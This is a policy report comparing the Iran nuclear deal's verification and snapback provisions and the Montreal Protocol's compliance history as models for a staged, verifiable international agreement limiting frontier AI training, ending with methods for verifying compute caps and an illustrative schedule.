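These are the main changes Iran made before Implementation Day. The pre-deal centrifuge counts come from the IAEA's 2015 report, and the uranium total comes from The Iran Primer's *UN* (2015). The final column is based on the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the report that triggered sanctions relief.

| | Before | 16 January 2016 |
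|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at the main Natanz plant | 16,428 | 5,060 |
| Centrifuges at Fordow, an underground plant | 2,710 | 1,044, none enriching uranium |
| Low-enriched uranium (weighed as a gas, uranium hexafluoride) | 12,639.6 kg | 300 kg or less |
| Arak reactor | Unfinished | Core vessel removed and filled with concrete |

The number of installed centrifuges fell by about two thirds, but the number enriching uranium at Natanz fell by only 45%, from 9,156. Iran cut its uranium stockpile by close to 98%. In December 2015 a ship left for Russia with more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of it, according to *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA*.

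Iran did all this within 90 days of Adoption Day and removed about 4,500 centrifuges in the first four weeks. It had a strong reason to hurry because sanctions relief would start as soon as the inspectors were satisfied, rather than on a fixed date.

Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), provided that the old UN sanctions on Iran would end as soon as the Security Council received the inspectors' report. The Council had settled this in advance, so no government could demand another concession or call another vote. Minsk II, by contrast, had left the comparable decision to the separatists.

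This worked well partly because the inspectors only had to count machines, weigh uranium and look at concrete. It is much harder to establish that *all* of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, because that requires showing that nothing is hidden. In November 2015 the IAEA said it could not give credible assurance of this for Iran. Because such a finding is hard to make, the negotiators made it only one of two ways to reach Transition Day, with the eight-year date as a fallback.

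The JCPOA also dealt better than the Agreed Framework with routes to a bomb outside the declared sites. Inspectors tracked uranium from the point where Iran processed its ore, and counted the rotor tubes and bellows used in centrifuges, so a secret plant would have needed a secret supply of both uranium and centrifuge parts. MIRI's proposed limits on AI research are meant to close a comparable route around its compute cap. If Iran objected to inspectors entering an undeclared site, the dispute could last no more than 24 days. Five of the deal's eight participants could decide it, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit.

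### How snapback works

The sanctions could come back by the following steps:

1. A participant takes its complaint to the Joint Commission, on which all participants sit. The commission has 15 days.
2. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then have another 15 days. The board's opinion is not binding.
3. The commission has up to five more days to consider that opinion.
4. If the complaining state is still dissatisfied and considers the failure significant, it notifies the Security Council.
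5. Within 30 days the Council votes on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
6. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

The wording of the vote in the fifth step reverses the usual effect of the veto. Russia or China can normally protect a friendly country by vetoing sanctions against it. Here they would have needed the Council to pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and any one of the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it.

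The procedure for restoring sanctions could take about 65 days. According to Kerry, the nuclear limits had lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, from under 90 days to a year. If Iran cheated openly, the sanctions would return long before it had that material. This margin was as important as the limits themselves. An agreement can let a country keep equipment that it could restart, provided that restarting takes longer than detection and response.

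Snapback was ill suited to small breaches. It restored all six resolutions at once, and Iran had said it would treat their return as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. A state that discovered a minor violation could therefore complain or end the deal, but had few options in between. Resolution 2231 softened the effect on companies by exempting contracts they had already signed from retroactive sanctions, provided the business was lawful under the deal.

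The procedure also gave Iran no comparable power. If the United States failed to provide sanctions relief, Iran could use the same complaints process, but taking the matter to the Security Council would have risked restoring sanctions on Iran. In practice, Iran's only remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments.

### What each side could take back

A US president could restore sanctions with a decision, while Iran's steps would take longer to reverse. Iran could not recall the uranium it had shipped abroad, and to replace it would have to enrich the natural uranium it received in exchange. To finish the Arak reactor to the old design, Iran would first have to make a new core vessel. The side whose steps take longer to undo runs the greater risk in going first, because it cannot quickly return to its starting position if the other side defaults.

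Iran kept some protection in case the other side broke the deal. It stored its spare centrifuges at Natanz under IAEA monitoring and could reinstall them within months. Critics would have preferred Iran to destroy them, but without the ability to rebuild, Iran would have had no means of retaliating and might not have signed.

The other powers could not take back everything either, because new sanctions could not recover unfrozen money that Iran had already spent. Sanctions also work only if companies and banks obey them, so restoring them changes the law before it changes trade. After the United States withdrew, it gave businesses 90 or 180 days to wind up their dealings with Iran, much less time than Iran took to replace 11 tonnes of enriched uranium.

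### From withdrawal to snapback

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal on 8 May 2018, despite what the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* calls Iran's "verified compliance". US sanctions also penalise foreign companies that do business with Iran, so most large European firms left the country even though their governments still supported the deal. Iran kept to the main nuclear limits for more than a year after the US withdrawal, without getting most of the trade it had been promised.

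Its breaches began in the summer of 2019 and grew by stages:

- **July 2019:** Iran exceeded the 300 kg limit and enriched above 3.67%, the highest level allowed.
- **September 2019:** It dropped the limits on centrifuge research.
- **November 2019:** It resumed enrichment at Fordow.
- **January 2020:** It said it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges.
- **January 2021:** It began enriching to 20%.
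- **February 2021:** It ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal.
- **April 2021:** It began enriching to 60%, close to the level for a bomb.

Iran justified the early steps by citing a clause in the JCPOA that let it stop meeting its commitments "in whole or in part" if sanctions returned, and said it would reverse them once it received sanctions relief. These steps resembled a proportionate response to a default. They left time for a settlement, and Iran could have quickly sold or diluted the first excess uranium. The later steps were harder to reverse because Iran's engineers learned to run advanced centrifuges, and no agreement could remove that knowledge. European governments could not replace the trade Iran had lost, so each step put pressure on countries that had little to offer in return.

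In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback itself. It had left the deal more than two years earlier, but Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt, according to a statement in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025).

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, succeeded five years later. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the snapback clause was due to expire. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Iran said its own proposals had shown good faith. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted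 to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, but that failed too (Nichols, 2025, *United Nations arms embargo, other sanctions reimposed on Iran*). The six resolutions applied again from 27 September, New York time, three weeks before the clause would have expired.

Iran argues that this was illegal because the E3 had abandoned the deal by their own conduct and had skipped the complaints procedure, according to IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. The E3 had opened that procedure in January 2020, but it never reached a conclusion. According to a United Nations record of the debate, Britain told the Council that Resolution 2231 required only a participant's notification. The resolution's wording favors Britain, but Iran's complaint points to an omission, since neither the deal nor the resolution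 states whether a party that has failed to meet its own commitments may still bring the sanctions back.

Snapback worked as designed, in that two permanent members opposed it and could not stop it, but it did not bring back the limits on Iran's programme. American sanctions had already cut off much of Iran's trade for seven years, so the UN measures added less than they would have in 2016. Snapback had also become slower than the breach it was meant to deter. In July 2024 the US secretary of state Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks, while the Council's part of snapback takes 30 days.

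### Where matters stand in 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before the snapback, and attacked Iran again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA had previously inspected almost daily. In November 2026 it still had no access to the bombed plants and could not verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% or 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The IAEA estimates that the 60% material could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The lower-enriched stock contains about as much uranium by weight as everything Iran held in late 2015, so Iran had replaced the quantity it gave up.

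The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, its first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has asked for "incremental steps" to let inspectors return. On 15 November, Iranian deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. He suggested the request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

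In January 2016 an IAEA report brought Iran sanctions relief, which gave it a good reason to admit inspectors. In the past 18 months, military action has twice followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a government that expects a report to help its enemies choose targets will not want one. Iran also has no obvious benefit to expect from readmitting the inspectors, since Trump said in November that there might be no need for a deal.

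### Were the deals worth making?

Supporters of the Agreed Framework point to eight years in which North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon. The two larger reactors would eventually have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year, but North Korea never finished them, even after the deal collapsed. Critics answer that the deal rewarded North Korea for postponing a problem. The deal let it delay accounting for any plutonium it had already separated, and it looked for another route to a bomb while it received the oil. Both sides are right about what happened, but the critics' case holds only if there was a better alternative in 1994. The Clinton administration had been considering an attack on Yongbyon, which could have started a war in Korea.

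The Obama administration defended the Iran deal on similar grounds. Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the deal cut off Iran's paths to weapons material and allowed "vigorous inspections". The deal's opponents objected above all to its expiry dates. The cap of 5,060 working centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, and the limits on enrichment level and uranium stocks in January 2031. Opponents argued that Iran could then legally build a much larger programme, with its economy already free of sanctions.

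This was a serious objection, but withdrawal brought the danger forward. Iran passed the limit on its uranium stock in July 2019, more than 11 years before the limit was due to expire. Those who wanted a longer and stricter agreement have not got one in the eight years since the US withdrew. They can reply that Iran chose to break its limits, and that bombing has since set its programme back further than the deal did. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. But nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence what happened to enough material for ten bombs, whereas in 2016 inspectors knew where Iran's 300 kg of low-enriched uranium was.

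The other main objection was that the JCPOA left out Iran's support for armed groups and most of the dispute over its missiles. The United States kept its sanctions over terrorism and human rights for this reason. Leaving these matters out probably made agreement possible, since the nuclear talks were already hard. But Iran could then obey every nuclear limit and still anger the United States, much as North Korea could maintain its freeze and still be suspected of enriching uranium. In both cases, a new US president judged the other country by more than the activities inspectors were checking, and could stop providing the promised US benefits without asking Congress.

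## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances

Negotiators fixed most terms of the two nuclear deals at the start. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 expected to revise it as the science improved, and within about five years they had agreed to replace its freeze and 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

The Protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, also destroy ozone.

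### From a freeze to a phase-out

Governments began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, from which Finke borrowed part of his plan for AI (Section 3). It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets a common goal and leaves binding limits to later agreements. The first limits came in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), and meetings in London and Copenhagen tightened them. These were the terms for industrial countries:

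| Agreement | Date agreed | Main terms | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | 22 March 1985 | Research and cooperation | September 1988 |
| Montreal Protocol | 16 September 1987 | CFCs: freeze at 1986 levels from July 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | 1 January 1989 |
| London adjustments | 29 June 1990 | No CFCs or halons from 2000, with a few exceptions | 7 March 1991 |
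| London Amendment | 29 June 1990 | Limits on more chemicals; a fund for developing countries | 10 August 1992 |
| Copenhagen adjustments | 25 November 1992 | No halons from 1994 and no CFCs from 1996, with a few exceptions | 22 September 1993 |
| Copenhagen Amendment | 25 November 1992 | Limits on further chemicals, including some CFC substitutes | 14 June 1994 |

Even the freeze began more than 21 months after the signing, because the treaty first had to enter into force and the first control period started six months after that.

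The procedure for handling breaches came later still. The 1987 text left the parties to work one out, and they adopted the final version only in 1992 (Werksman 1996, *Compliance and Transition*). A committee of ten parties considers complaints, as well as reports from governments that expect to miss their own targets. It makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which can offer aid, issue a caution or suspend treaty rights, including the right to trade. Setting the limits first carried little risk here, because a government that kept to the freeze lost almost nothing if another broke it.

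### How parties tighten limits without ratifying again

The parties can change the rules in two ways. An amendment can add new chemicals, but it binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment changes the size or timing of cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and it binds every party automatically.

An adjustment starts from a scientific and technical assessment. Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change if it includes most of the developing countries and most of the industrial countries that vote. The new limit normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

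Adjustments took effect much sooner than amendments. The London adjustments took about eight months, whereas the amendment agreed on the same day took more than two years. The Copenhagen adjustments took ten months, according to the date in the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, and the amendment took nearly nineteen. Adjustments also bind governments that have stopped ratifying amendments. In June 1996 Russia had still not accepted the Copenhagen Amendment, but the adjustments had already moved its deadline for ending CFCs four years earlier.

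A legislature that ratifies the Protocol therefore consents in advance to limits it has not seen. It has some protection, since its government can object at the meeting and leave the treaty after giving notice. The parties have made little use of the voting rule. In July 2026, two countries sought one seat on the compliance committee. According to a meeting record from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, a vote on the seat would be the first in the Protocol's history.

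### Later deadlines, money and a trade ban

Developing countries had caused little of the damage and also wanted refrigerators. The Protocol let those that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person each year delay their cuts by ten years. For CFCs, the ten years ran from the 2000 phase-out date agreed in London, so developing countries had until 2010, fourteen years after the industrial countries' deadline of 1996.

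A drawback of the delay was that some factories could keep producing legally. Even after their own phase-out, industrial countries could make up to 15% of a baseline amount to supply developing countries. Smugglers could divert chemicals from countries where they were still legal to countries where they were scarce. Werksman cites an estimate by the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 matched the amount the EU could legally make that year.

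Industrial countries also agreed to pay into the Multilateral Fund, which had a budget of $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries such as China and India joined. Its budget for 2024–26 is $965 million, and its twelve three-year budgets so far add up to $6.2 billion. In *Pioneering environmental change*, the Fund reports $4.5 billion in grants and 10,584 approved projects in 144 countries. Advisers estimate that the Fund will need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–29. Governments planned to negotiate the figure in November 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

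The Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays only the agreed extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Developing and industrial countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves each grant. Under longer agreements, the committee releases money in instalments, after an independent check that the country has stayed within its consumption limits, and can reduce later payments if the country exceeds them.

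Under the London Amendment, a developing country that cannot meet its targets because the promised money or technology has not arrived can notify the secretariat. The notice does not by itself excuse the country, but nobody may start compliance proceedings against it over that failure until the parties have met and decided what to do.

The protocol bans parties from trading controlled chemicals, and certain products that contain them, with states that have not joined. In 1993 the parties considered extending the ban to products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, and decided this was not yet practical.

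The ban also encourages states to ratify amendments, because a state that has not accepted an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment covers. In 2009 Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of CFC substitutes to a country that had not accepted the relevant amendments. In *Decision XXIII/27*, the Meeting of the Parties found that this export breached the Protocol but required no further action, because Russia had since tightened its rules.

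### Russia misses its deadline

The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in 1988 as an industrial country. Russia ratified the London Amendment in January 1992, within weeks of the Soviet collapse, but could not afford to carry it out. It met its targets through 1995 only because its industry was shrinking. In October 1994, Russia warned the other parties that it would probably miss the deadline, which was more than a year away.

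Russia asked for up to five more years to comply, financial help and no new trade restrictions. It argued that the Soviet collapse excused it and that it was poorer than some of the countries it was supposed to help fund. By some measures its income per person was below that of Brazil, which, unlike Russia, could draw on the Fund.

In December 1995 the parties to the Montreal Protocol gave Russia part of what it wanted. *Decision VII/18* recommended aid but made payment depend on Russia settling any questions about its reports and conduct. It also let Russia export controlled chemicals to industrial countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if those countries did not resell them. By implication, Russia could not export them to other industrial countries. The parties set no new deadline, so other governments could not cite one as a precedent.

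Russia objected and demanded a vote. The secretariat answered that, by established practice, a decision opposed by only one party still passed by consensus. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one" and thinks it may matter more than the decision, because a party in breach could no longer block the response.

The money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that also helps countries outside the Multilateral Fund. The GEF divided its grants into three parts, and before releasing the second it required confirmation that Russia had satisfactorily answered the compliance committee's questions.

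In 1996 Russia used 13,955 tonnes of the chemicals it should have given up, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, but its CFC use had fallen by about 40% in a year. In *Decision X/26* (1998), the Meeting of the Parties accepted Russia's plan to finish the phase-out by 1 June 2000 and agreed to treat it as a party in good standing while it kept to the plan. If it did not, the parties would consider cutting off its supply of the chemicals.

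Donors paid Russian CFC producers to close because aid to the factories that used CFCs was not enough. Those factories had little reason to switch while the producers sold CFCs cheaply. The scheme cost about $27 million and covered seven enterprises, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). Russia had about half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons in 1998, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*, which also reports that donors paid only after confirming the closures. The World Bank would monitor the sites for another five years.

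Before it stopped, Russian output doubled from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000. The World Bank report doesn't explain the rise, but producers knew the closing date and had good reason to sell as much as they could before then. Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000 and closed CFC production on 20 December 2000. The Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol noted in *Decision XIV/35* that Russia's figures for 2001 confirmed the phase-out. However, the World Bank later found one medical aerosol maker still using CFCs.

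Russia was therefore nearly five years late by the Copenhagen date, but only one year late by the London date it had ratified. The earlier deadline may not have made Russian factories close sooner, but it put Russia in breach from 1996, which gave the other parties grounds to demand reports and attach conditions to aid.

Russia's case is good evidence that patience and money can help a government that wants to comply but can't. It is weaker evidence about a government that could comply but would rather not, because Russia admitted the problem early, still wanted access to its partners' markets and depended on their goodwill.

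### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The protocol required every party to stop making CFCs by 2010, apart from small exempted uses. One CFC, CFC-11, was used mainly in foam. Old foam leaks it slowly, so scientists expected emissions to continue at a declining rate. But *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (± 5,000), or a quarter, after 2012. Yet countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

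The evidence came from air samples at remote sites. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was still falling, but about half as fast as before. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by half, which suggested a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases that the wind carried from eastern Asia.

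Changes in air circulation could account for at most half of the estimated increase. Demolition of old buildings was an unlikely cause, since it should have raised emissions slowly and mostly in rich countries. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan helped to locate the source. They recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* combined the readings with models of how the wind carried the gas, and traced about 7,000 extra tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* put this at 40% to 60% of the global increase, and nobody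 has located the source of the rest.

China inspected factories in 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the rise. Eastern China's emissions had also returned to their earlier level by 2019, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). Enforcement is the most likely reason, though the inspectors found far less illegal production than the air measurements implied.

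The breach lasted at least five years before anyone published evidence of it, and locating its source depended on two stations that happened to be downwind. In a later case, emissions of another controlled chemical, HCFC-141b, rose between 2017 and 2021 while reported production fell. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* could not identify the source, because the regions with good enough measurements produced only about 30% of the world's emissions. In July 2026, nearly four decades after the treaty was signed, the Fund set aside $9.25 million for three regional monitoring projects, according to *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

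### How far the comparison with AI holds

Companies that gave up CFCs could switch to substitutes, and the Fund and the GEF helped countries that could not afford them. Russian aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbon propellants, and most of those that received grants regained much of their market. An AI developer under a training cap could keep selling its existing models, but it would have no substitute for the more capable model it had planned to build, which is a harder problem than being unable to afford one.

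Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has few suppliers, an assumption behind Belfield's six-company chip registry. But buying out AI developers would cost far more than closing Russia's CFC producers. At the chip price in the MIRI draft, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $3 billion, more than a hundred times what donors spent on the seven Russian enterprises. The CFC-11 case also showed that an industry with few known suppliers can have hidden ones. The MIRI draft's estimate of smuggled chips suggests that AI already has this problem.

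The most important difference is that a violator could gain more from a forbidden training run than from making illegal CFC-11. Whoever made the CFC-11 earned some money, but this did not weaken other countries relative to China or give them a reason to restart their own production. The ozone treaty could therefore survive a five-year delay in detecting the violation (Section 2). A forbidden training run might take less than two weeks and give its owner a lasting lead. It also releases nothing that a neighbouring country could sample from the air, so inspectors would need much more cooperation from the country they suspected.

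Adjustment without ratification would be useful even in an agreement between only the United States and China. A two-thirds vote would require both countries, so neither could outvote the other, but they could agree to lower a compute cap without sending it back to the US Senate each time. Training methods improve too quickly for a cap to keep up if every change needs ratification.

A ten-year delay for the weaker party would not work between rivals. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China is right, one extra year of training could reverse that lead. Countries without frontier developers could reasonably have longer to set up inspectorates, as long as the cap applied to them from the start. If it did not, a developer could move its training there, much as smugglers exploited the uneven CFC deadlines.

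The trade ban would also work better on other countries than on the two main parties, the United States and China. If both joined, they could refuse to sell advanced chips to states that stayed out, which would have few other suppliers. The same threat would do little to persuade China to join, because China already cannot buy the best American chips.

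## Designing a staged and verifiable agreement on frontier AI

The parties to an AI agreement would need evidence from chips, buildings, electricity meters and employees, because a training run, unlike CFC-11 emissions, can't be detected by sampling the air. Inspectors could collect some of this evidence within weeks of signing, but other kinds require equipment that nobody has built yet. These lead times limit the order in which drafters can schedule the duties.

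### What each method can show, and how soon

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce roughly a hundred verification methods. They assume the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They rate a method's feasibility "high" if they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. They have low confidence in most of these estimates.

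| Method | What it can detect | How a state might evade it | Feasibility and preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips, owners and locations | Gaps between a state's account and other records | Leave chips off the list | High, under 1 year |
| Satellite images, visible and infrared | Large buildings with heavy cooling and steady heat | Build underground, or inside an ordinary industrial site | High, under 1 year |
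| Power and network sensors in data centres | Work that does not match the declared use | Slow down training so that it resembles inference | High, 1–3 years |
| Inspections that count chips | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Show dummy equipment, or move chips between visits | High, under 1 year |
| Chip location, from the delay in a chip's reply to a known server | Chips that have left their declared region | Extract the chip's secret key and fake its replies | High, 2–4 years |
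| Re-running samples of declared training | False accounts of how a developer made a model | Fake the records, or split one large run into several small ones | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Any violation that employees know about | Use a small, loyal team and watch it closely | High, under 1 year |

Most of the hundred methods would need years of research before they could be used. Those that could be ready sooner usually rely on access for inspectors instead of new technology. For example, an inspector could find out what a data centre is doing by reading the code it runs. This needs no new equipment, but it exposes some of the most sensitive information a developer has.

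*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the developer use its declared chips as it claims? Did that use follow the rules? Did the declared data centres do anything else? Are there any undeclared data centres? A verification system is only about as good as its answer to the hardest question, because a cheating state will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch.

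The last of these, finding hidden chips, is the hardest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that this search is the first part to fail as violations require less compute. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15%. It looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. If they also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start.

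Power data can help reveal a large site because it puts a visible load on the electricity grid, though a state could hide that load by generating its own power. At a declared site, inspectors can also compare the electricity bill with what the declared chips should use. The comparison works poorly if the site mixes old and new chips.

Inspections are the most dependable of the quick methods, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now. But they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, and simple tricks can defeat them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas carrying copied serial-number stickers. One man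 allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to count the machines and check that they run.

Avellar and Grunewald expect a workable system for locating chips in about one year, while the table gives two to four years. Their estimate is shorter because it is for checking exports, where a system is useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. A system for checking treaty compliance has to withstand a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. In the first years, inspectors could use location data to decide where to look, but not to prove that a state had complied.

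Checks on what chips are doing will probably arrive last. Re-running a sample of someone's training requires a data centre that neither side can use to steal the other's models, and setting one up could take one to six years. Security features inside the chips would reveal more, but today's chips are probably not secure enough, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, but it does not address undeclared chips. The checks on chip use in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise depend on how much of the world's chip stock the monitors cover.

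One check on chip use could be ready within a year. Inspectors can divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between the groups. Each group can still process customers' text queries, but the groups cannot share data fast enough to train a large model together. Better methods of training across distant sites could make this check ineffective.

Employees are the other early source, since building frontier models still takes many people. Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254 contributors, and OpenAI's on GPT-4 lists 287 without counting Microsoft's staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that a government cannot easily silence them, and that whistleblowing programmes accept anonymous reports and perhaps pay for them. They can't say how well this would work against a state that picks its staff for loyalty.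 Employee reports will also become less useful as AI takes over more of the work.

### Legal devices for putting duties in order

Governments would use Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to start a stop at signature through provisional application (Section 1). The article allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Such arrangements can last for decades, as governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. But unless the states agree otherwise, any of them can stop applying the treaty provisionally by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. The article sets no notice period, so an AI agreement should add one. The stop should also rest on powers that each government already has, since its legislature will not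 have passed anything new.

Duties that need new laws fit better in a framework treaty with later protocols. Legislatures would approve the goal and the institutions, and the parties could adjust technical limits as they do under the Montreal Protocol. The parties could adopt a protocol on inspectors before they agree on one for chip design. But a state can join the framework and none of the protocols, so each protocol has to benefit the states that join it.

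A fixed date suits a duty that a government can certainly perform by then, such as switching off a data centre. A trigger is better for a duty that is worth little until something else is ready. For instance, chip sales that depend on inspection should start when the inspectors report, since a fixed date may come too early. A trigger also needs a fallback date, and someone who gains nothing from delay to judge whether it has been met.

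Article 60 of the Vienna Convention sets out how states may respond to a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty has only two members, the injured state may suspend or terminate it, in whole or in part. If it has more, the other members can do the same by unanimous agreement. A specially affected state can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other member can suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every member's position, as a secret frontier training run might.

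Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the two sides would argue over whether a late inspectorate counts as a material breach. The convention also requires three months' notice before a party suspends or terminates a treaty over a breach, except in cases of special urgency. At the speeds the MIRI draft assumes, 100,000 H100s could complete seven runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules for breaches, so the drafters can specify when a delay counts as a material breach and shorten the notice period.

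### Should a safety stop ever be suspended in retaliation?

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not respond to a breach by suspending provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. One army's abuse of prisoners, for example, does not release the other from its duties to the prisoners it holds. This exception was written with treaties such as the Geneva Conventions in mind, so a government could easily argue that it doesn't cover a compute threshold, even though a limit on AI training is also meant to protect people. If the parties want a stop to remain binding after a breach, they have to write that into the agreement.

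The case for keeping a stop in force after a breach is that a second dangerous model does not remove the danger from the first. If the fear is that a system will escape human control, a government that answers a violation by training its own adds to the danger, including to its own citizens. Its rival may therefore not believe a threat to do so. But a stop that survives every breach leaves the government that complied still bound, with nothing to withhold in response (Section 2), and a government that expected this would not sign.

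Whether a state may suspend a restriction after the other side violates the agreement should depend on what is being stopped. If testers have found that a particular model can run destructive cyberattacks unaided, nobody should be able to suspend the hold on it, because releasing it would harm both countries whatever the other side had done. Nobody should be able to suspend warnings about incidents either. A general compute threshold is a cruder rule, and many runs just above it are probably harmless. An injured state could reasonably suspend that limit, but only up to the size of the violation and only at sites with inspectors inside. Before doing so, it should withdraw benefits, since that endangers nobody.

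Someone who thinks the next large training run might kill everyone would reject this compromise and make the threshold permanent too, as the MIRI draft in effect does. Sanctions and force would then be the only responses to a breach.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below illustrates how these parts could fit together. It is not a forecast of what any government will accept, and its numbers are placeholders that experts would have to replace. It covers two leading states, one (the leader) 6 to 12 months ahead of the other (the follower) in AI, and a wider group of states that make chips or host data centres.

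| When | Duty | Who verifies it | Matching duty of the other side | If either is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Each leading state stops training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and switches off its listed training sites, for 30 days at a time | The other state, by infrared satellite and a power meter at the gate | The same, though the leader lists more sites | The other may restart its own sites after 7 days' notice |
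| First day | Each warns the other of a serious AI incident within 24 hours | No one directly, though whistleblowers may expose a silence | The same | The other keeps sending warnings |
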